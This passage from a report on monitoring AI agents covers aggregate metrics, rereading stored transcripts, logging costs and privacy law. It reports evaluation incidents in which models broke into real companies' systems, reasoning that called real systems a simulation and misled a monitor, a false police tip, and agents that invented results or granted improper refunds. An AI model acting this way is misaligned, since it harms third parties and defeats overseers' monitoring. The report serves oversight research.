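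At its worst, the routing error affected too many requests for averaging alone to hide it. Suppose the fleet from the earlier examples had the same fault, and misrouted requests had a mean quality score of 0.8 instead of 0.9. If 16% of requests were misrouted, the mean for that hour would fall by 0.016, about 11 times the standard error for an hour's 42,000 requests. If only 1% were misrouted, the mean would fall by 0.001, less than the hourly standard error, and the drop would take about a day of data to detect. An average can reveal such a fault early, but only if someone scores live answers and the fault lowers the score.

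Splitting the scores by model and type of hardware would also have helped separate the faults. Anthropic's customers couldn't have done this from their own traces, which don't normally show which of the provider's machines handled a request. But a customer with content capture on could have searched its stored replies for odd characters and found the date they first appeared.

### Problems that only totals can show

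Published accounts of a dashboard catching a language model's bad outputs before users did are hard to find. That doesn't mean such catches are rare, because a company has little reason to write about a fault it caught and fixed quickly, but often has to explain one that users discovered first. The closest documented cases are changes that appeared in totals but that nobody could have seen in a single transcript.

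The clearest finding comes from Claude conversations. Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues sampled over 500,000 interactions that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose over the period, with a sharp increase around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. Reading two troubling conversations from different months would not have shown that such conversations were becoming more common.

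The researchers could also see from the totals that the rate rose within the high-risk topics, so a change of topics couldn't explain all of the increase. People had begun to bring more personal topics to Claude, which could have raised the overall rate even if Claude treated each topic the same way.

Beyond that, the cause is unclear. The rise roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it continued for months instead of jumping on the release date. Users may have become more willing to discuss their troubles, or more vulnerable people may have started rating their conversations. The researchers drew this chart afterward, so it can't show that a live dashboard would have led anyone to act in June.

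Anthropic's agent study has a simpler example, although it concerns a change in use and not a fault. The study measured how long Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, worked before it stopped or a user interrupted it. The median stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for months, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. Someone reading the longest sessions could have seen what the agents were doing, but would have needed the percentile to see that such sessions were getting longer.

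OpenAI began measuring sycophancy after the GPT-4o episode. It built a test for it, trained GPT-5 to avoid it, and then checked a random sample of live replies. In early A/B tests, OpenAI found that GPT-5's main chat model was sycophantic 69% less often than the latest GPT-4o with free users, and 75% less often with paying users.

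## What has rereading stored transcripts uncovered?

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its own stored transcripts for anything similar. The search found serious harm that nobody had noticed when it happened, but it also exposed several weaknesses of rereading old traces.

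### Three incidents in six runs

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. The review found three incidents in which a model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. In each case, the model's task was to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. According to the prompt, there was no internet access, but it was available because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the exercises.

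The three incidents involved six runs, because four runs of one exercise attacked the same company. In that incident, the most serious of the three, Claude Opus 4.7 obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of the company's live data. The other two incidents involved Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model.

The earliest incidents dated from April, so the evidence had been stored for about three months. The two victims Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed anything. Users had complained about the sycophantic GPT-4o and the faulty Claude servers, but there would have been no complaints to lead anyone to look for these incidents.

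Before the incidents, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but it says it generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts after the evaluations. A random 1% sample of the 141,006 runs would have had about a 6% chance of including at least one of the six, and a 10% sample would have had about a 47% chance. Once Anthropic searched for this particular problem, it found all three incidents within about a day.

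### The batch that the search missed

The July review missed a set of transcripts from runs that also turned out to have had internet access. Anthropic reported on 9 September that it had relied on an AI agent to do the search so that it could disclose the incidents quickly. Staff came across the missed transcripts in August while gathering material for METR, which Anthropic had asked to investigate.

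Those transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a third party's systems. The model had tried to abandon the exercise after accidentally making its target unreachable, but a fault in the test software prevented it from stopping. Anthropic found the record about seven months after the incident. The run was not among the 141,006 runs, so reading those more carefully could not have uncovered it.

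Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. These included all those from its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, as well as transcripts from training environments, sub-agents and many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity. A first pass flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude then reviewed them. The search found the four known incidents again and nothing else of similar or greater severity.

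Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, recommend that a search for rare events prioritise not missing any, because people can easily check the few transcripts it flags. Anthropic's wider scan had the same priority, but it produced 9.2 million flags, too many to check by hand, since even a minute each would take over 150,000 hours. The result therefore depends heavily on Claude's judgement in the second stage.

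Finding the four known incidents again is a useful but small check on the scan. Even if they were typical of all such incidents, a search that catches only 47% of incidents would find all four about 5% of the time. They were probably also easier to find than unknown incidents, because Anthropic had already studied them. The first stage looked only for signs of internet access, so it could have missed a run that did harm without leaving such signs.

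The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* says that almost no other developer could run a search on this scale, and that Anthropic still took until August to find an incident from January. Anthropic didn't start looking until July, and it found the January incident before it began the wider scan, so the size of the scan doesn't explain the delay.

The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*, a Russian-language article that cites Bloomberg, reports that in October Anthropic disclosed more unintended actions, which it considers less serious than the earlier incidents. In one, Claude Haiku 4.5 used an online form to send the police a false tip about a murder.

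Freedom Bunker's *Claude Calls The Cops* (2026), an article on a partisan website, dates the tip to 18 July and Anthropic's discovery of it to 28 September, 72 days later. Anthropic had already published the results of its wider scan by then, so the scan must have left out that transcript, missed the problem or rated it as minor.

Similarly, OpenAI did not learn until August of a June 2026 incident involving a Medicare portal. This case supports rereading transcripts only if OpenAI learned of the incident from a transcript.

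### Why the proportions are not production rates

Six runs in 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500, roughly as rare as in the fleet example. In the wider scan, the first stage flagged 1.9% of transcripts. Neither figure is an estimate of how often Claude does harm in ordinary use.

The exercises instructed the models to attack something, and Anthropic ran them without the classifiers and monitoring it normally uses to prevent misuse. Anthropic later tested newer Claude models' cyber classifiers on the first three incidents and found that they would have blocked all three. It also believes such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to conduct a cyberattack.

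The rate of 1 in 23,500 may be far too low for the situation that caused the harm, because all of the incidents came from exercises built by one partner and the review also covered runs where the set-up had no comparable fault. In a later simulation, an automated auditor tried to provoke such behaviour, and Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic also warns against reading these percentages as real-world rates.

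The proportion also depends on which transcripts the search includes. The four known incidents involved seven runs out of 481 million transcripts, or about 1 in 69 million. That is almost 3,000 times rarer than 1 in 23,500, but only because Anthropic added hundreds of millions of transcripts from other work. Some of those were sub-agent logs, so the total is not a count of separate tasks.

The 1.9% also measures something different, because a transcript can contain a web address without the model having connected to it, and a connection can be harmless. Only about seven of the 9.2 million flagged transcripts belonged to a known incident.

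### A closer reading changed the explanation

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Claude's reasoning repeatedly referred to the real systems as part of a simulation, and Anthropic took that as evidence that the model believed they were.

By September, Anthropic had changed its mind. It now attributed the behaviour partly to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify continuing, and partly to recklessness in pursuit of a task. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

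Some of the new evidence came from showing separate copies of the same model each tool result in the Mythos 5 transcript without its surrounding context. The copies classified 79% of the results as likely signs of a real system. In the original run, the model's reasoning clearly identified such signs in only three cases, or about 1% of its actions.

Anthropic also replayed the run from just before the model committed to its harmful plan, adding evidence that the systems were real. The model then acknowledged that they might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%. But it still acted against outside systems in about 45% of replays, the same as without the added evidence. It abandoned its original route only when a message stated outright that it had reached a live machine on the public internet.

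These experiments cast doubt on the model's stated reasons, but they don't establish that it lied. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading. The company also relied heavily on other language models to grade the results, and people could not check all of those grades.

Replays also showed that one encouraging transcript, though accurate, recorded an atypical run. In that run, the internal research model stopped its attack on its own after realising that the target was real. In July, Anthropic thought this might be a sign that more advanced models respond more appropriately, although it cautioned that three incidents were not a controlled comparison. When it later replayed the run from the point where the model had stopped, the model stopped again only about 5.5% of the time.

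The model's stated reasoning also misled an automated reader. Anthropic tested its offline monitor, which reads transcripts after a run, and a classifier that blocks dangerous actions in Claude Code.

| | Mythos 5 | Internal research model | Opus 4.7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Would the offline monitor have caught the run? | Probably not | Yes | Yes |
| Actions that the Claude Code classifier would have blocked | 66% | 7% | 55% |

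The offline monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions in the Mythos 5 run, because the model's reasoning repeatedly claimed that it was in a simulation and the monitor treated the actions as allowed. Without the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. In the internal research model's run, however, the monitor would probably have missed the attack if the model had not written in its reasoning that it had caused harm. An operator may therefore need to check each transcript twice, once with the reasoning and once without.

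So far, nearly all of this analysis comes from Anthropic. The company has published the Mythos 5 transcript, which lets outsiders check one of the seven runs, and has given METR broad access to transcripts and staff for at least eight weeks. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR's 5 November report about Anthropic covers the company's use of AI in research and is separate from the investigation of the incidents.

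### Would a network alert have been faster?

A much simpler control, an alert on the first connection to an outside address, might have caught all four incidents earlier, because the exercises were supposed to have no internet access. The alert would not have depended on interpreting the transcript, so model output describing the environment as a simulation could not have suppressed it.

Anthropic's July account largely supports this view. The company acknowledged that checking every internet path beforehand and monitoring the evaluation logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner. It also thought it and Irregular could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly.

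An alert when Mythos 5 first reached the internet could have given someone time to stop the run before the model's most harmful actions. The model reached the internet at about its 30th action, and the most harmful actions began after about the 1,400th. There was much less time in the Opus 4.7 run that Anthropic studied most closely. That model found the real company at about action 1,816 and began downloading details of the company's users about 25 actions later. Preventing that harm would probably have required an automatic block, unless an earlier connection had already triggered an alert.

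Network records should also produce fewer false alarms than a text search, because they show actual connections.

Since July, Anthropic has introduced a classifier that blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person when a model unexpectedly gains internet access or aggressively probes its test environment. The company also asks outside evaluators to run cyber evaluations without internet access by default and to monitor network activity continuously. Anthropic reports that its new blocking monitors reliably catch the behaviour in the incident transcripts. These monitors are more complex than a plain network alert, so the case for a plain alert depends on the timing of the runs and Anthropic's own admissions.

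An alert on outside connections works only when such connections are forbidden. In August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test in which the institute had deliberately given it access. The false police tip also came from a task that allowed outside connections. Freedom Bunker reports that Claude's task was to invent and carry out sample tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in and entering personal data, but not submitting forms. Connecting to the police website was therefore normal, and only the content of the form was false.

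An alert also doesn't show what a model did after connecting. Anthropic needed the transcripts to work out which organisations to notify, what the models had taken and how they had responded to signs that the systems were real. For the four incidents in sealed exercises, it would probably have been better to discover the problem through a network alert and then investigate it using the transcripts.

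### What benchmark scores conceal

Network alerts are also little help when an agent misuses tools it has permission to use. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, found several examples by inspecting the logs behind benchmark scores. They ran nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web browsing, science and customer service, with 21,730 runs costing about $40,000 in total.

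The researchers used Docent to search 2,184 transcripts from four of the benchmarks. They wrote questions about six kinds of behaviour, including breaking instructions, using tools incorrectly and taking shortcuts, and a judge model answered the questions for each transcript.

Some apparent successes came from shortcuts. In eight cases, agents that were supposed to research a question on the web found the benchmark's answer there, though in some cases they decided not to use it. In another benchmark, agents had to reproduce the results of scientific papers by running the original code. One agent ran into errors, typed invented values into the program and claimed success.

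Very different failures also received the same score. An agent scores zero whether it declines to answer or leaks a customer's credit card details. In simulated airline tasks, one agent charged $2,010 to the wrong payment method although the customer had a budget of $1,000. Another refunded $200 when its instructions allowed $100. The benchmark could record that these tasks had failed, but not how much the mistakes would have cost a real customer or airline.

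Those airline examples come from a set-up that Kapoor and colleagues later excluded from their results. They found in the logs that the agent's prompt contained examples from the test itself, which made its scores meaningless. The flaw was in the benchmark's official code, and the researchers had already spent about $1,000 on the runs when they found it. The agents did make the wrong charges, but these cases can't be used to estimate how often agents with a sound set-up would do the same.

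People checked 116 flagged transcripts across three of the questions and agreed with the judge 87% to 100% of the time, depending on the question. They did not measure how many cases the judge missed, so the study's counts may be too low.

In their follow-up, Kirgis and colleagues examined the airline benchmark more closely, using runs of 13 newer and older models. Half of its 50 tasks were flawed. Nine had expected answers that conflicted with the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or grading. Excluding these tasks raised the average share of tasks that an agent completed on all five attempts from 20.8% to 40.0%. Part of that rise was to be expected, because the researchers began by looking for tasks that almost no agent passed. But they also checked each task by hand, and an earlier study had found many of the same flaws.

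Reading the transcripts also revealed a difference between Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo, which had roughly equal overall scores. In 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer pressed the agent to break the airline's policy. GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely as Gemini 2.5 Flash to give in and grant an improper credit, refund or upgrade.

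## What does it cost to keep and read traces, and what do privacy and law allow?

Anthropic could find a January incident in August because it still had the transcript. For the hypothetical fleet handling 1,000,000 requests a day, keeping the text would cost very little. Having a model read the text would cost far more, and privacy law limits how much of it a company may keep and for how long.

### Storage

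All the prices here are assumptions. If each trace stores the full prompt and reply of every model call, the refund agent's three calls come to about 8,000 tokens, or 32 KB at four characters a token. Timings, identifiers and tool spans might add 8 KB. At 40 KB a trace, the fleet produces 40 GB a day, or 1.2 TB in 30 days. Keeping those 30 days of traces in plain cloud storage at $0.02 per gigabyte a month would cost $24 a month. A searchable database costs more. At $2 per gigabyte ingested, it would cost $80 a day, compared with about $37,000 a day for the agents' own model calls.

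Long runs take up much more space if the tracing software saves the whole prompt at every step. The 50-call agent from the earlier cost example sends 1,325,000 input tokens, or about 5.3 MB of text, but its last prompt has only 51,000 tokens and includes nearly everything from the earlier prompts. A fleet of such agents would produce 5.3 TB a day if it saved every prompt in full and about 0.2 TB if it saved each message once. At $2 a gigabyte, that would cost $10,600 a day for full prompts and about $400 for single messages. Saving each message once works only if the trace also records when the agent shortened or summarised its context. Otherwise, a reader can't tell what the model's prompt contained at a given step.

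### Judging every trace or a sample

A judge model can read just the refund agent's last prompt and reply, about 3,100 tokens, instead of all three calls. The judge's instructions add 900 tokens, and its verdict takes 100. At the same prices as before, $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, each trace costs 1.8 cents to judge.

The table compares three ways of using such a judge on the fleet, which produces 20 harmful outputs a day. The main judge has 90% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate. In the second row, a model at a tenth of the price screens every trace first, with 70% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. The main judge then reads only the traces the cheaper model flagged, keeping 90% of the harmful ones and clearing 90% of the false alarms.

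| Method | Judge cost per day | Harmful outputs found | False alarms | Cost per harmful output found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main judge reads every trace | $18,000 | 18 | 1,000 | $1,000 |
| Cheap judge first, then main judge | $1,980 | 12.6 | 1,000 | $157 |
| Main judge reads a random 1% | $180 | 0.18 | 10 | $1,000 |

Randomly sampling 1% of requests cuts the bill by 99%, but it also cuts the number of harmful outputs found by 99%, so the cost of finding each one stays the same. The sample is still good value for common faults. If a fault affects one request in 100, the sample contains about 100 cases a day.

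Judging every trace with the main judge adds almost 50% to the agents' own model bill, while the two-stage method adds about 5%. People also have to read about 1,000 flags a day, which at a minute each and $40 an hour costs roughly $680, a third of the cost of the two-stage judging.

Measured costs vary more than these assumptions do. The compact traces that Zhang, Li and colleagues tested cost about 0.7 cents each to read, or about $7,000 a day for a million traces. Reading the same number of their full traces would cost about $60,000 a day. Sauron costs about $3 a run, so running it on all million traces would cost about $3 million a day. Running it only on the 1,000 or so traces that a first judge flags would cost about $3,000 a day.

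### How many teams record and evaluate

Recording agent activity is much more common than evaluating live traffic. In LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering*, 89% of respondents reported some form of observability for their agents, and 62% had tracing detailed enough to inspect individual steps and tool calls. By comparison, 37.3% ran online evaluations, which score live traffic, and 52.4% ran offline evaluations on fixed test sets.

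LangChain, which sells software for tracing and evaluating agents, collected 1,340 responses through a public survey between 18 November and 2 December 2025. The sample is not representative of companies in general, since 63% of respondents worked in technology and 49% at companies with fewer than 100 people. People who answer such a survey are probably more interested in tracing than most, so the true shares may well be lower.

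The gap remains among respondents who already had agents in production, of whom 71.5% had full tracing and 44.8% ran online evaluations. The survey doesn't show how much traffic those evaluations covered, so a team that scores one request in 10,000 would count the same as one that scores them all. LangChain's *State of AI Agents*, an earlier survey, put online evaluation at 32.5%, which suggests slow growth if the two samples are comparable.

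Cost may explain some of the gap, since storing traces is much cheaper than judging them. But LangChain's respondents cited cost as a barrier to putting agents into production less often than in previous years. *AI Agents in Production 2025*, a survey by another vendor, Cleanlab, found that 63% of enterprises planned to improve observability and evaluation in the following year.

### What privacy measures cost in detection

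The text that shows the refund agent gave a false reply also contains the customer's name, order and perhaps the reason for the return. Other agents handle medical questions or bank statements. Companies that leave content capture on can protect this text in several ways, but each makes some harms harder to find.

**Redaction.** Software can replace names, addresses and card numbers with labels before it stores a trace. A reviewer would still see the mismatch between the refund error and the false claim. But if the software replaces every order number with the same label, nobody can see that the agent refunded the wrong order. Giving each number its own consistent code keeps the orders distinguishable, although whoever holds the key can link a code back to a customer. If the software also removed amounts, a reviewer couldn't see that an agent with a $100 limit had refunded $400.

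Redaction software also misses some personal details. If each trace contains five and the software catches 99% of them, the fleet still stores 50,000 details a day that should have been removed. Some customers can also be identified from their story, even without a name or number.

**Short retention.** Deleting traces after 30 days has little effect on a search for something that happens 20 times a day, because the store always holds about 600 cases. It matters more for very rare faults and for questions that nobody has asked yet. A fault that affects one request in 50 million would appear in a 30-day store only about half the time.

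Anthropic's incidents show that a company may not know what to look for in its traces until months later. A 30-day limit would have deleted all four incidents before anyone looked. A six-month limit would have preserved the April incidents but not the one from January. These were test transcripts rather than customers' conversations, so the privacy case for deleting them was weaker. A company can keep flagged traces longer than the rest, but this preserves evidence only of problems that its judge already recognises.

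**Access limits.** A company can keep all the text and let only a few people open it, perhaps only when a judge has flagged the trace. An investigator can then still read the evidence after a complaint, but nobody reads ordinary traces, so nobody notices a new kind of harm by chance. The company also can't measure the judge's recall unless reviewers may read a random sample of the traces that the judge passed, so an exception for a small, logged sample seems worth the loss of privacy.

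**Zero-retention contracts.** Some business customers have contracts that bar the model provider from keeping any of their text. According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the company never logs inputs or outputs on its zero-retention service. On its standard API, it removes them from its logs after 30 days unless the law requires otherwise. The customer can still keep its own traces, so a shop with such a contract could find the false refund itself. But the provider can check requests only while it is handling them, so it can't search past traffic for a fault that affects many customers a little.

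**Summaries without raw text.** A company can have a model summarize each trace and then delete the text. A summary such as "Refund tool returned an error; agent claimed success" preserves the finding with almost no personal data. But the summary will include such a mismatch only if someone thought to ask the model to compare the tool's result with the agent's claim, a limit that Clio's descriptions share. Once the text is deleted, nobody can check the summary against it or use it to answer a new question.

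For most fleets, the best compromise is probably to judge every trace soon after it is recorded, delete most of the text within weeks, and keep the flagged traces and a small random sample for longer in redacted form. If the judge misses a harm, the text of that trace would then be kept longer only if it happened to be in the random sample.

### Leaks and court orders

Stored conversations are also a target for attackers. In January 2025, researchers at the security company Wiz found a database belonging to the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek open to the internet without a password. It held more than a million lines of logs, including users' chat histories and secret keys. DeepSeek closed it after Wiz reported the problem. Wiz showed that outsiders could read the logs, but did not show that anyone else had. Agent traces carry a similar risk because tool call inputs can include the tool's credentials.

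Courts can also override a company's promise to delete data. *The New York Times* sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in late 2023. Engadget's *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data* reports that in May 2025 the court ordered OpenAI to keep its chat logs so that the newspaper could look for evidence. OpenAI argued that the order was an overreach and conflicted with its promise to remove deleted chats within 30 days. According to the law firm Duane Morris' commentary, *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*, the court reasoned that even short-lived data can matter once a lawsuit begins. The court thought it was too early to decide whether the burden was proportionate, and it denied OpenAI's request to reconsider.

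The order covered ChatGPT's free and most paid consumer plans, its Team plan, and API customers without a zero-retention contract. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu. Zero-retention traffic also fell outside it because OpenAI had nothing to preserve.

The two sides later agreed to end the duty. The Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), filed on 9 October, released OpenAI from preserving new logs as of 26 September. OpenAI had to keep the logs it had already set aside, except for requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to continue preserving logs from accounts linked to websites that the news organisations had named. The ordinary duty to preserve evidence in a lawsuit still applied.

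OpenAI says that only a small, audited legal and security team can open the preserved data, and only to meet legal obligations. OpenAI therefore kept millions of people's deleted conversations without using them to find harmful replies. In a separate dispute in the same litigation, the court later ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs 20 million conversations with identifying details removed.

For an operator, the case means that a judge can suspend a 30-day deletion policy. Such an order doesn't affect text that the operator never stored, but the operator can't use that text to find harm either.

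### What EU law requires

The EU AI Act has the clearest logging duties, but they apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. According to the National Law Review, these include AI for employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, all listed in the Act's Annex III. AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices, is also high-risk. An agent that screens job applicants would normally be high-risk, while a shop's refund agent normally would not.

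Three articles deal with logs:

- Article 12 covers design. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 12*, a high-risk system must be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system's operation.
- Article 19 requires the provider, the company that puts the system on the market, to keep the logs under its control for at least six months.
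- Article 26(6) puts the same minimum on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The European Commission's *Article 26* adds that the period must suit the system's purpose, and that other laws, especially on data protection, can change it.

For the fleet, six months of traces would come to about 7.3 TB, or roughly $146 a month in plain storage.

The Act sets minimum log fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where the log must include the times of use and the input that produced a match. For other systems, the appliedAI Institute advises working out the necessary data from the system's purpose and a risk assessment. Article 12 doesn't mention prompts or replies, but a company would have a weak case for logging only timings and status codes if its agent's main risk is making false statements.

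*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that even recording inputs, outputs and tool calls is not enough where people and AI work together, because many serious failures happen when people are confused about who is responsible or when nobody exercises oversight. For example, a trace of a hiring agent might show a recruiter's approval but not whether the recruiter had looked at the application.

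None of these logging duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved their start to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already in use on those dates are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The regulation also lets the EU's AI Office order the companies it supervises to retain any data it needs for an investigation, so regulators as well as courts may be able to stop companies from deleting traces.

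The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is already in force, and it covers the refund agent if the shop serves customers in the EU. Article 5 requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for its purpose, and forbids keeping it in identifiable form for longer than that purpose requires. It doesn't specify a number of days. A shop could reasonably argue that it needs a few weeks of text to check its agent's claims. Keeping every conversation indefinitely in case a new question comes up would be much harder to justify.

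Customers can also ask a company to erase their data. If the hash chain in a tamper-evident log covers the conversation text, deleting the text leaves an entry that nobody can verify. An operator can avoid this by storing the text elsewhere and putting only its hash, calculated with a random secret value, in the chain. The operator can then delete the text and the secret without breaking the chain.

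### Does anyone have to read the logs?

The AI Act requires monitoring but doesn't set a number of traces that anyone must read. Under Article 26(5), deployers must monitor a high-risk system on the basis of its instructions for use, suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk, and report serious incidents. A deployer would have to review 200 transcripts a week if the provider's instructions called for it, but a dashboard may be enough if that is what the instructions specify.

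Some companies may struggle to produce the logs. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says that most mid-sized companies have retention policies but often can't prove that the policies cover their AI systems or that anyone knows how to retrieve the records.

In 2026, US federal bodies were still requesting comments and issuing guidance, and guidance does not by itself oblige a private company to keep traces. According to the law firm Pillsbury, a request for comments from the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation covered ways to audit agents' activity and keep their actions traceable. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, listed how often to monitor and how to balance automated and human-validated monitoring among its open questions. In May, CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, joined the National Security Agency and partners in Australia, Canada, New Zealand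 and the United Kingdom in releasing guidance on adopting agents.

An older US rule for health data comes closer to requiring that someone read traces. The Security Rule of HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, requires hospitals, insurers and their contractors to regularly review records of activity, such as audit logs and access reports, in systems that hold electronic patient data. That would include an agent with access to patient records. But an access report shows who opened a file and when, so a hospital could probably comply without reading what its agent told a patient.
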